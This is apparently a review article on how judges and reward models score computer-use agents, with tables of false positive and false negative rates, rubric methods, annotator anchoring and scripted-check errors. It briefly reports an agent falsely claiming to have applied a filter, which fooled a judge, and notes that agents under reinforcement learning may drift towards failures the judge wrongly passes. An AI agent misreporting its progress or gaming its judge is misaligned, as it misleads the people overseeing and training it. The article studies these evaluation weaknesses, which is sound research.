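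On the benchmark's 30 Chrome attempts, SE-WSM-7B gave the right verdict on 21, the same as its base model. On the 242 attempts in other categories, it got 128 right and the base model got 141. Most of SE-WSM-7B's errors outside Chrome were successes it rejected. It passed 8 of the 16 successful Chrome attempts but only 20 of the 123 successes elsewhere, including none of the 14 in LibreOffice's presentation program and none of the 8 in the email program Thunderbird. The base model also passed a smaller share outside Chrome (58 of 123, against 12 of 16), so part of the drop is because those attempts are harder to judge. The Chrome sample is small, and some of its tasks may have been in the training set. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to narrow training data.

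Training models as agents raised the 7B model's judging accuracy by 10 points but lowered the 32B model's by 2. GUI-OWL-32B wrote much shorter reasoning than the model it was trained from, which may be why it judged worse.

Letting the scorer abstain can reduce both kinds of error. Lin and colleagues combined three judges (two models, one of them with both prompts) and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the attempts they called failures were actual failures. However, the judges disagreed on about 94 of the 272 attempts, which got no verdict. A developer can discard these when filtering training data, but not when measuring how often an agent succeeds.

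Some errors come from gaps in the record. In one task, an agent successfully compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size, so the judge had no evidence. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the judge use the computer after the agent has finished. The judge reads the record first and, if that isn't enough, can open earlier screenshots, run commands or click through the programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and judge, it agreed with human verdicts on 92.9% of OSWorld attempts, compared with 84.7% when the same model read only the recorded screenshots and actions. Checking this way is easier in a sandbox than on a live shop, where the judge might need the user's account to look up an order.

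### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues kept to the recorded trajectory but changed how the judge reads it. Their Universal Verifier is a series of prompts to a general model, usually GPT-5.2, and works as follows:

1. The model writes a rubric from the instruction alone, before it sees the attempt. In earlier versions a single call wrote the rubric and scored it, and the criteria drifted towards whatever the agent had done.
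2. It rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones for each. A confirmation that appeared briefly in the middle of a long attempt can therefore still count.
3. It scores the rubric from the agent's text, then again with the screenshots. Where the two conflict, the screenshots decide.
4. It looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate, such as an extra item in the cart.
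5. It gives the process grade for the whole rubric and, separately, a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

An attempt with 47 screenshots takes about 65 calls to the model.

According to Rosset and colleagues, better rubrics alone account for roughly half of the gain in agreement with human labels. The most common flaw in rubrics was a criterion the user had never asked for. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket prices and links, so a good attempt scored only 5 out of 9 and failed. Under the new rubric, it scored 5 out of 6. The invented filters and review pages in Web-Shepherd's checklists are the same kind of flaw.

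Some scoring criteria are conditional, so a criterion for buying ordinary blueberries might count only if organic ones are unavailable. An agent also loses points only once for each mistake. One agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname and chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for choosing the wrong member, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

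### Verdicts from three verifiers

CUAVerifierBench, the benchmark that accompanies the verifier, has two sets of attempts, all by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The researchers' own annotators labelled the internal set, which has 140 attempts at WebTailBench tasks. Outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the second set, which has 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks on live websites. At least two people judged each attempt in the second set.

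The researchers compared their verifier with two existing prompted judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge reads the actions and a selection of relevant screenshots, but not the final answer. The researchers also reran both judges with GPT-5.2 in place of the original models. Each cell gives the false positive rate, the false negative rate and Cohen's kappa.

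| Verifier | Model | Internal set | Online-Mind2Web set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 24% / 0.31 | 60% / 12% / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% / 0.43 | 28% / 18% / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 33% / 0.44 | 40% / 12% / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% / 0.33 | 26% / 29% / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% / 0.64 | 8% / 31% / 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failure, though it missed nearly a third of the successes in both sets.

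Switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 cut their false positives sharply and raised their false negatives. Rosset and colleagues say only that GPT-5.2 is the most conservative scorer they tried. That fits the results from their own system, where several models scored identical rubrics on the internal set. GPT-5.2 passed none of the failures and missed 28% of the successes, while GPT-5.1 passed 12% of the failures and missed 14% of the successes. A model that requires more evidence to pass an attempt will produce fewer false positives and more false negatives, even if it is no better at telling successes from failures. This may affect WebJudge most because it receives only selected screenshots, and a strict model would fail an attempt if they don't show proof of success. WebJudge's kappa on the internal set fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

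The researchers conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than the model. Their tests support this for overall agreement. On the internal set with GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge. With o4-mini, it had a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. But its very low false positive rate also depended on the model. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the failures, not far below the 45% for WebVoyager's judge. It needed GPT-5.2 to pass almost none.

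The kappa of 0.64 on the internal set is probably also too high. The lead researcher ran 32 experiments over three weeks, each time revising the verifier and measuring its agreement with human labels on this set. Some of the final agreement may therefore be specific to these 140 attempts. The Online-Mind2Web set is a fairer test in that respect, but its labels have a different problem.

### Labels that changed after the verdict

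The outside annotators judged each Online-Mind2Web attempt twice. First they saw the task, the unscored rubric and the attempt. Then they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. The kappa of 0.58 uses the second set of labels. The table gives the counts for a single comparison of the two stages, reconstructed from the published rates. These counts reproduce both published kappas.

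| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that annotators called successful | 29 | 17 |
| Attempts that the verifier called successful | 15 | 15 |
| Attempts that both called successful | 11 | 11 |
| Successes that the verifier called failures | 18 | 6 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The verifier's verdicts were the same in both columns. Its agreement with the annotators improved because they withdrew 12 of their 29 success labels. Individual annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their outcome judgments, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure, in line with the verifier.

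The annotators may have been correcting real mistakes. One described an agent that found the right list of maps on a transit website but never gave it to the user, and another agent that chose a Porsche although a cheaper one was visible in the results. Anyone can check these facts against the screenshots, so at least some of the changes were improvements. But people also tend to defer to a confident, detailed explanation. The researchers could have separated the two effects by showing some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict with equally detailed reasoning and counting how many changed their minds.

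Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, but this holds only for the labels annotators gave after seeing the verdicts. Before they saw any verdicts, two annotators agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, while the verifier's kappa against the labels from that stage was 0.39. After seeing the verdicts, the annotators agreed more often (82.5%), but their kappa fell slightly to 0.53 because they marked fewer successes, which made chance agreement more likely.

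The same team questioned labels in AgentRewardBench. An expert reviewed 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues had marked as successes and in which the agent had stopped within its step budget, and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected attempt, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot.

The 0.27 that Rosset and colleagues call a false positive rate is the share of claimed successes that one reviewer disputed. With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The reviewer applied the team's own guidelines and looked only at successes, so the check couldn't find runs that the original annotators had wrongly marked as failures. Outside Mind2Web, WebPRMBench takes its correct actions from successful runs that Lù and colleagues also collected, so some of the correct actions in these step-level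 tests may come from attempts that a stricter reader would call failures.

### Scripts as a standard

Scripts are consistent, but they check only the solutions their authors thought of. In AgentRewardBench, the official scripts missed 44% of the successes and passed 197 test attempts, 32 of which the experts marked as failures.

Cui and colleagues audited the scripts that grade OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. They reviewed every attempt the scripts passed and found no errors among them. Two annotators then reviewed the attempts the scripts failed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, one annotator found 37 real successes and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, about 9% of the benchmark's 361 tasks.

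The scripts rejected these successes because they did not cover every valid way to complete the task. When asked to switch Chrome's language to Korean, the agent used a typed command, but the script accepted only changes made through the menus. Another task was to rename a photo after the mountain in it. The agent named it "Mount Huashan.jpg", which the script rejected, although it accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In a third task, the user asked for a new column in a table without saying where, and the script checked only column C.

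Errors like these make a judge look worse than it is. The judge that Cui and colleagues built had a precision of 79.2% on Claude's attempts when measured against the scripts, and 94.0% when measured against the human labels. The gap was larger for a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, at 61.9% against the scripts and 88.5% against the human labels. A team that tests a judge only against scripts could discard a good one, or tune it to reject the same unusual solutions that the scripts reject.

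### Small audits in training pipelines

Many teams check the judge in their training pipeline by comparing it with people on a sample of attempts, rather than using a public benchmark, and report one agreement figure. In *Weblica*, GPT-4o's verdicts select the recorded attempts the agent first learns to imitate (51,700 passed) and then serve as its reward in reinforcement learning. The evidence that these verdicts are sound is their 88% agreement with human evaluations.

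Two judges that both agree with human labels on 88% of attempts can make very different errors. Suppose people label 100 attempts, 30 of which succeeded, and the judge disagrees with them on 12. If all 12 are failures that the judge passed, its false positive rate is 17%, and 29% of the attempts it admits to the training data are failures. If all 12 are successes that it failed, the training data contain no errors but lack 40% of the good attempts. The first case is worse for an agent that learns by imitation. Reporting the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would distinguish the two cases.

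A sample of 100 is also too small to compare judges closely. With 88 agreements, the true rate could plausibly be between 80% and 93%, so another judge with 84 agreements might be just as good. Agreement can also differ between sites, as it did in the *Hippo* audit, and 100 attempts spread over 20 sites would leave only five to check each one. That is enough to find a site where the judge is almost always wrong, but not one where it is wrong a quarter of the time.

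Audits also go out of date during reinforcement learning, because the agent changes in response to the judge's verdicts. Late in training, it may produce the kinds of failed attempts that the judge tends to pass by mistake, and an audit of early attempts can't measure how often this happens.

### Where demonstration-trained models would be at risk

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter have been tested on ranking and in search, but the studies above include neither. Measuring their false positive and false negative rates on whole attempts would require a new test, though the prompted judges' mistakes suggest which errors to check for.

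Both models take the agent's stated reasons as input. The GPT-4o judge made an error when it accepted an agent's false claim to have applied a filter, and WebArbiter made a similar one on GitLab when it relied on a description of a click on the wrong element. Training on demonstrations may make such errors worse. A model wrote the experts' reasons in the WebPRM Collection with hindsight, so correct actions there usually come with accurate, confident accounts of progress. A failing agent can also write confidently about its progress.

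The reward model probably also has trouble with agents that stop too early. The annotator who described the Porsche and the transit maps noticed that many failures happened at the end, after a mostly correct process. Every demonstration in the training data ends with the task complete, so an early stop appears as a mistake only if one of the models that supplied rejected actions proposed it. A checklist item for placing the order would help with the abandoned cart, and an item for reporting the answer would help with an agent that finds the right list but never reports it.

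Reward models could also reject real successes because their checklists include invented steps or because routes and layouts are unfamiliar. SE-WSM-7B, although trained differently, rejected most real successes in programs it hadn't trained on. Uniformly low scores don't harm best-of-N search, but a developer who used them to decide which attempts count as successes would lose most of the good ones.

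AgentRewardBench has the data needed for a first test of Web-Shepherd's verdicts against human labels. Its records include the agents' actions and reasons and the accessibility trees, and Web-Shepherd can read pages as text. A researcher could score every step, use the 196 development attempts to choose a rule for turning the scores into a verdict (for example, a threshold on the final step's score), and apply the rule unchanged to the other 1,106 attempts. Those are 811 failures and 295 successes, enough to estimate the false positive rate to within about 3 percentage points and the false negative rate to within about 5, if the rates are similar to GPT-4o's. The test would also show whether a threshold that works on WebArena still works on WorkArena, where Web-Shepherd ranked steps little better than chance.

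## Changes of platform, task type and task length

The proposed test on AgentRewardBench would still cover only websites. Developers also want to score agents that work on phones, in spreadsheets or in scientific programs, on tasks that take dozens of steps. The Mind2Web splits don't cover these cases. Most tests that do cover them use prompted judges, but three teams have trained scorers at least partly on demonstrations.

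### Phones, desktops and websites

*OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to answer yes or no to whether a proposed action helps with the task. The good examples are about 163,000 steps from seven public collections, mostly of expert demonstrations. Simple rules turn these into about 151,000 bad examples, for instance by choosing the wrong element, repeating a click that had already worked, or typing before selecting the text box. Another rule cuts a recording short and adds an action that ends the task, so the training data deliberately include cases like the abandoned cart. Phones supply 58% of the steps, desktop programs 23% and websites 19%.

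The test set, OS-Critic Bench, has 738 steps. An untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed an action for each step, and people judged whether it would advance the task. Valid actions that differ from the recording therefore count as correct, unlike in the Mind2Web ranking test. The table gives the percentage of steps that each scorer judged correctly.

| Scorer | Training | Phone (438 steps) | Desktop (152) | Web (148) |
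|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 58.4 | 61.2 | 54.7 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Same model, then phone data | 59.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| SE-WSM-7B | Same model, then desktop data | 50.9 | 50.7 | 41.2 |
| OS-Oracle-7B, first stage | Same model, then imitation of written judgments on all three platforms | 63.5 | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| OS-Oracle-7B, final | First stage, then reinforcement learning | 70.8 | 65.8 | 62.2 |
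| GPT-5 | General | 69.2 | 73.7 | 59.5 |

OS-Oracle-7B beat its base model by 12 points on phones, 5 on desktops and 7 on the web. The desktop and web figures have standard errors of about 4 points, so only the phone gain is clearly larger than noise. Reinforcement learning added 7 points on phones, which had the most training data, and nothing on the web. Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helped WebArbiter most on data like its training set.

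Wu and colleagues did not hold out a platform, so the closest substitutes are the two scorers trained on only one. GUI-Critic-R1 was trained only on phone data, yet its accuracy rose 6 points over its base model's on the web and less than 1 point on phones. The web gain seems to come from greater leniency rather than transfer. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) imply that it approved 18 more good web steps than its base model and 9 more bad ones. It approved at least 117 of the 148 web steps. Approving more steps raises accuracy when most of them are good, as they were here.

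SE-WSM-7B had the opposite problem. It approved only 10 of at least 78 good web steps and only 6 good desktop steps, although desktop was its own platform. It also rejected most successes outside Chrome in CUARewardBench.

OS-Oracle-7B was less useful in practice than one might expect from its accuracy on phones. It checked each action of the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which generated another whenever OS-Oracle-7B rejected one, up to three times. This raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld from 29.2% to 31.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks out of 361.

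### Judging from video

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained an outcome reward model that sees only the instruction and a video with one screenshot per step. It never reads the agent's actions or reasons, so a false claim to have applied a filter can't mislead it. The 53,000 training trajectories come from three sources:

- AgentNet, with about 23,000 recordings by people on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu.
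- ScaleCUA, with about 7,000 recordings on desktops, phones and the web.
- OSWorld, with about 23,000 attempts by 30 agents, which scripts labelled as successes or failures.

The first two sources contain almost no failures, so GPT-5.2 created some by writing new instructions that suited the screens in a recording but that the recording didn't fulfil. For the cereal recording, the new instruction could ask for a different cereal. The model is therefore trained partly on demonstrations and partly on success labels.

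The test set contains held-out trajectories from the same sources as the training set, so every platform in it also appears in training. The next table compares the 8-billion-parameter model with its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Each cell gives accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, in that order. The error rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test set | Attempts | Before training | After training |
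|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, agents | 189 | 71.4% / 22% / 35% | 82.5% / 13% / 22% |
| Ubuntu, people | 200 | 69.0% / 7% / 55% | 84.0% / 16% / 16% |
| macOS and Windows | 200 | 66.5% / 10% / 57% | 89.0% / 16% / 6% |
| Android | 200 | 64.5% / 19% / 52% | 83.5% / 28% / 5% |

Training raised accuracy on every test set, mostly because the model rejected far fewer successes. It also accepted more failures on every set except the Ubuntu agents. The false positive rate was highest on Android, which had the least training data because only ScaleCUA, the smallest source, includes phones. A 4-billion-parameter version did worse on Android, where training raised its false positive rate from 26% to 46%.

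The Ubuntu agents' attempts are the most realistic test because their failures are real. In the other three sets, the failures come from rewritten instructions like those in the training data, which may make them easier for the trained model to recognise. The trained model led the best prompted judge, Seed-2.0 Pro, by 5.5 to 8 points on those three sets but trailed it by 2.6 points on the agents' attempts. That 2.6-point gap is only five attempts, and the 189 attempts covered only ten tasks, so the two could be equally good on this set.

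### Prompted judges on five platforms

Prompted judges are not trained on demonstrations, but their results can show which platforms are harder to judge. For the OGRBench benchmark in *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,409 attempts from five environments and labelled them with scripts. The benchmark has 700 successes and 709 failures overall, but the balance differs by platform. In one set-up GPT-5-mini called every attempt a failure, so its accuracy on each platform equals the share of failures there, which was 79% on macOS and between 47% and 56% elsewhere.

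*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares three judging methods on this benchmark. ZeroGUI shows a judge the last few screenshots and takes a vote over several answers. OS-Themis, from Li and colleagues, checks intermediate milestones. AdaptRubric, the paper's own method, gives the judge a rubric suited to the type of task. Each method used up to ten screenshots per attempt, and the accuracies below are averages over eight judge models.

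| Platform | Share of successes | ZeroGUI | OS-Themis | AdaptRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 53% | 86.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Phone | 52% | 81.1% | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| Windows | 44% | 83.1% | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| macOS | 21% | 95.1% | 89.4% | 95.1% |
| Web | 52% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

macOS looks easiest for all three methods, but a judge that failed everything would already score 79% there. OS-Themis had its highest accuracy on macOS and also its lowest F1, 71.6.

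AdaptRubric comes close to testing a held-out platform, because its rubrics came entirely from phone tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them after studying 232 attempts from two phone benchmarks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld. AdaptRubric scored higher than ZeroGUI by 5.5 points on phones, 4.9 on the web and at most 0.4 on the three desktop systems. The phone gain may be inflated, because AndroidWorld also supplies the phone attempts in OGRBench. The web gain isn't affected by this overlap, so rubrics from phone tasks do seem useful on websites. But the two methods also choose screenshots differently, which could explain part of the difference.

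### Unseen phone apps

Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, tested a demonstration-trained scorer on new phone data. An agent proposes several actions, and the scorer, an adapted Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to pick the one recorded in the demonstration. During training it also learns to predict a compact representation of the next screen. Unlike the world models that describe or draw the next page, it does not generate the next screen when scoring. It is used only when the agent's confidence is low.

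Yu and colleagues used AndroidControl and AITZ as familiar data and GUI-Odyssey as unfamiliar data. GUI-Odyssey's tasks are longer and move between apps. AndroidWorld runs the agent in live apps and checks whether the task succeeded. The table gives two agents' success rates without and with the scorer.

| Test | GUI-Owl-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl (familiar, steps) | 40.4% → 42.0% | 55.6% → 57.1% |
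| AITZ (familiar, steps) | 34.8% → 35.1% | 44.5% → 45.6% |
| GUI-Odyssey (unfamiliar, steps) | 33.7% → 34.7% | 52.1% → 52.1% |
| AndroidWorld (whole tasks) | 15.2% → 22.3% | 27.7% → 40.2% |

On GUI-Odyssey, the gain was 1.0 point for one agent and 0.06 for the other. Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that the scorer transfers to unseen environments, but the evidence is weak, especially for Qwen3-VL-8B. The gains on familiar data were also small, so the results don't show a sharp drop.

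The much larger gain on AndroidWorld, 14 of 112 tasks for Qwen3-VL-8B, may reflect how the tests count success. The first three compare each action with the recording, so they count a good alternative as wrong. They also require the right position on the screen, which the scorer can't correct because it only chooses among the agent's proposals. AndroidWorld accepts any sequence of actions that completes the task, as the live web tests of Zheng and colleagues did.

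Most of the AndroidWorld gain came from learning to pick the recorded action, which alone raised success from 27.7% to 36.4%. Predicting the next screen added about 4 more points.

### Specialised software

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompted judge on phones (AndroidWorld), ordinary desktop programs (OSWorld) and scientific programs (ScienceBoard). The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was given the instruction and the final screenshot. The agents used the same model, and the success labels came from the benchmarks' own scripts.

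| Benchmark | Base rate | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 45% | 79.3% | 15.4% | 30% |
| OSWorld | 44% | 68.2% | 27.9% | 25% |
| ScienceBoard | 24% | 42.9% | 24.8% | 40% |

The two drops in precision have different causes. AndroidWorld and OSWorld have almost the same base rate, so the first drop, from 79.3% to 68.2%, comes from the judge passing nearly twice as large a share of the failures. From OSWorld to ScienceBoard, the false positive rate fell slightly while precision fell by 25 points. With ScienceBoard's error rates and OSWorld's base rate, precision would be

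$$\frac{0.443 \times 0.60}{0.443 \times 0.60 + 0.557 \times 0.248} = 0.66$$

Only about 2 of the 25 points therefore come from the judge's errors, and the other 23 come from the agent succeeding less often.

The judge did get worse at recognising successes on ScienceBoard, missing 40% of them, but this does not affect precision much.

VeriCUA itself is also prompted, but it looks for more evidence. It explores the software, writes requirements for the task, and then checks each one through the screen or through code that reads files and databases. On ScienceBoard it recognised 60% of successes, the same share as the simple judge, but its false positive rate was only 5.4%. It abstained on 30% of the attempts, and the researchers count abstentions as failures.

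One AndroidWorld task required a single video, but the agent recorded three. VeriCUA detected the extra clips in the phone's media store, while two other methods marked the attempt as successful. Another method, which had a model write a checking script for each task, had a false positive rate of 21.7% on ScienceBoard. Sun and colleagues attribute this to scripts that looked for the software's data in the wrong place.

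The researchers judged that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were real successes that the official script had wrongly marked as failures. Correcting such labeling errors would probably also lower the simple judge's 27.9% false positive rate on OSWorld, narrowing the gap with AndroidWorld.

### Criteria that belong to another task

A change of task can mislead a judge even in a familiar app. In one AndroidWorld task, the user wanted "Hello, World!" at the top of an existing note, but the agent typed it below a sentence about watering plants. ZeroGUI and OS-Themis both passed the attempt and wrongly reported that the new text was the first line. A general check that the requested text is in the right file would also pass it. In another task, the user wanted to set the line length in the code editor VS Code to 50, but the agent entered 50 in a related option. A judge that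 looks for the value 50 would pass that attempt.

Xiong and colleagues describe three ways a judge's criteria can go wrong. They may include checks from another type of task, miss a detail of the instruction, or require something the user never requested. AdaptRubric first assigns the task to one of eight families, such as finding information, editing, deleting or sending a message, and retrieves that family's rubric. It then adds zero to two checks specific to the instruction, each of which must be based on words in the instruction.

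With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, accuracy on OGRBench was 81.5% with neither part of the rubric, 84.9% with the family rubric alone, 85.2% with the specific checks alone and 86.9% with both. The note shows why both can matter. With the family rubric alone, the judge did not check the position. The specific checks mentioned the top of the note, but with them alone the judge still misread the order of the lines. The judge marked the attempt as failed only when it had both parts.

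In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the type of task matters. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains text records of agents that call software tools rather than use websites. For each item, the scorer picks the better of two trajectories for the same request, so guessing gives 50%. The first two scorers in the table are general reward models trained on comparisons of model responses, and the other two are prompted judges.

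| Task family | Pairs | Inf-ORM 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single turn, easy | 144 | 79.9% | 64.9% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Planning, single turn, hard | 158 | 74.1% | 70.6% | 74.7% | 62.2% |
| Planning, several turns, easy | 109 | 70.3% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 64.0% |
| Planning, several turns, hard | 73 | 65.0% | 61.4% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 69.8% | 75.4% | 73.8% | 69.4% |
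| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 58.5% | 56.9% | 55.9% | 84.8% |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 275 | 66.9% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 69.7% |

GPT-5 was the best scorer at recognising good refusals but did no better than chance on hard planning over several turns. Qwen-Plus had the highest average over the seven task families, 70.0%, but was close to chance on refusals. The refusal family has only 51 pairs, but the 29-point gap between the two scorers there is too large to be noise. A scorer with a high average can therefore be almost useless on one type of task.

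Wang and colleagues found that the mistakes also differed by family. When tools were irrelevant, scorers often preferred an agent that called them to one that answered directly. After an error, they rewarded an agent for repeating the exact call that had failed. When a user changed the request halfway through, weaker scorers preferred an agent that completed the original plan. In the cereal example, such a scorer would pass an agent that bought the cheapest box after the user had switched to the largest.

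### Long tasks

On long tasks, a judge may miss the decisive evidence because it reads only the last few screenshots, or because it reads the whole attempt and overlooks the evidence among dozens of similar screens. Li and colleagues call the second problem "evidence dilution", in which many small successes hide the one failure that matters. In a phone task from *VeriCUA*, the agent chose a park even though a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Its answer read well, and two of three judges passed it.

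Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of cutting screenshots by giving ZeroGUI either the last two or the last ten. With ten, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.0% and recall from 70.7% to 84.9%, while precision stayed at 84.9%. The judges with two screenshots therefore erred mostly by marking successful runs as failures. One of the eight judge models has identical results in both settings, probably because of a copying error. Without it, the accuracy gain is 6.7 points instead of 5.9.

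Judging every screenshot in turn can cause the opposite error. DigiRL, as Li and colleagues ran it, checks one screen at a time and passes the attempt as soon as one appears to meet the goal, so each extra step is another chance to pass a failed attempt. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the screens in a failed attempt, and its errors are independent, it passes 18% of failed ten-step attempts and 45% of failed thirty-step ones. On OGRBench, this method with Qwen3-VL-30B had a false positive rate of about 56%, compared with 21% when the same model judged only the last two screenshots.

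OS-Themis tries to avoid both problems by breaking the attempt into milestones. One prompt selects the steps that matter, and a second checks each by comparing the screens before and after the action. A third looks for missing milestones or lenient checks and can send the milestones back for revision. A fourth gives the verdict. Li and colleagues found that OS-Themis had higher accuracy and precision than ZeroGUI's two-screenshot version with every model they tested.

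That advantage did not hold when Xiong and colleagues gave both methods ten screenshots. OS-Themis averaged 82.7% accuracy and ZeroGUI 85.0%, although OS-Themis still had higher precision (88.0% against 84.9%). Some of OS-Themis's original lead may therefore have come from seeing more of the attempt. However, ten screenshots is a tight limit for a method designed to search the whole record, and Xiong and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. The Universal Verifier avoids the limit by rating every screenshot against every criterion, but this takes much more computation.

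Fitting more screenshots into a model's input can also mean shrinking them. Song and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B was 68.0% accurate at judging attempts on macOS and Windows when given the final screenshot at 720p, but 51.0% accurate when given all the screenshots at 360p. The prompts also differed, so resolution may not explain the whole drop. The effect of resolution is clearer in their trained 8B model, which improved from 81.5% to 84.7% when they raised the resolution from 360p to 720p. To make room for the larger images, they removed large blank areas and parts of the screen that hadn't changed since an earlier frame.

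Song and colleagues conclude from their trained model's 89.0% on the macOS and Windows attempts that video works better than a few screenshots. But that model also differs from the screenshot judges in its training. The published precision and recall also imply that the 200 attempts included 151 successes when the screenshot judges were scored and 100 when the trained model was, so the two groups of results probably don't use the same labels.

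Plan-RewardBench tested a range of scorers and found that accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several scorers did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for prompted judges, probably because they read both trajectories of a pair at once, while the general reward models score one at a time. Accuracy was low on exchanges with few turns, highest on those with a medium number and low again on those with the most.

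The sharp drop rests on few examples, because few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens. Trajectories average between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens in every task family, and the longest has 29,622. The hard planning tasks are also several times longer than the easy ones with the same number of turns, so some of the loss that appears to come from length may come from harder requests.

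## When the agent is better than its demonstrators

Most agents tested so far failed more often than a careful person would. But agents have improved quickly, and a reward model may now have to score attempts that are better than the demonstrations it was trained on.

An agent can be better than its demonstrators by succeeding more often, for example by buying the right cereal in 98 attempts out of 100 where they manage 90. It can also take a shorter or different route, or do something they couldn't, such as comparing the price per ounce at every online grocer in the country in the ten minutes before a sale ends. Researchers have tested only higher success rates in any depth, and they compared stronger agents with weaker ones rather than with people.

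### New routes and new tasks

In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. For each task an agent did successfully, they divided its number of steps by the number a human annotator had needed, then averaged these ratios.

The nine-action cereal purchase would score 9/6, or 1.5. Most of the agents scored about 1.0. OpenAI's Operator achieved the highest success rate by taking longer routes. It scored 2.6 and took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks.

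Operator spent some of the extra steps rereading the task's requirements and correcting filters it had missed. Demonstrations contain little of this rechecking, especially after researchers trim the detours. A reward model that learned to estimate progress from a step's position in a recording might count a recheck as no progress, even when it catches a mistake.

A reward model can also learn to penalize an agent for taking a shorter route than the expert. Kim and colleagues give the example of an expert who clicks on a search box while another model types "Sony Camera" directly into it. Typing directly saves a step, but if their filtering rules miss the case, Web-Shepherd learns to score the shorter route lower.

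Developers already train agents to take shorter routes. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) describes a web agent trained first on recorded trajectories and then with reinforcement learning, where scripts checked most of the outcomes. Reinforcement learning cut the average number of steps by 30% and changed the routes the agent took. When asked for rentals in SoHo, for example, the agent had used the search bar, which returned flats in other neighbourhoods, but after reinforcement learning it used the neighbourhood filter. Scripts supplied the main reward, so the result doesn't show whether a reward model trained on demonstrations would have encouraged the same change.

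These benchmarks contain almost no tasks beyond the demonstrators' ability. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* classifies each task by how many steps human annotators needed, so a person has done every task. Mind2Web contains only tasks that crowd workers recorded themselves doing.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

Operator completed 61.3% of Online-Mind2Web in 2025, and four of the other five agents completed about 30%. The best agents of 2026 complete nearly all of it. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Hark's Handoff at 97.67% (293 tasks) and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3% (292 tasks). Careerflow reviews submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard, and the developers pay for the review.

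When an agent succeeds this often, its measured failure rate depends heavily on the human labels. Yutori (2026) gave its own agent a success rate of 94.5%, which outside reviewers raised to 97.3%. This cut the number of failures from about 16 to 8, so the reviewers seem to have accepted half of the attempts that Yutori had counted as failures.

Scores from other leaderboards are hard to compare with these. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard reruns agents itself but has stopped adding new models. Its best result is 42.33%, for GPT-5. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* tracker, last updated in April 2026, ranks Browser Use Cloud first at 97.0%, a score from the developer's own automatic judge.

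None of these sites gives a success rate for people, and Steel.dev lists the human score as not available. An annotator completed each task when the researchers built the benchmark, but this doesn't show how often another person would get it right on the first try. The best agents fail on 2% to 3% of tasks, so people have little room to do better.

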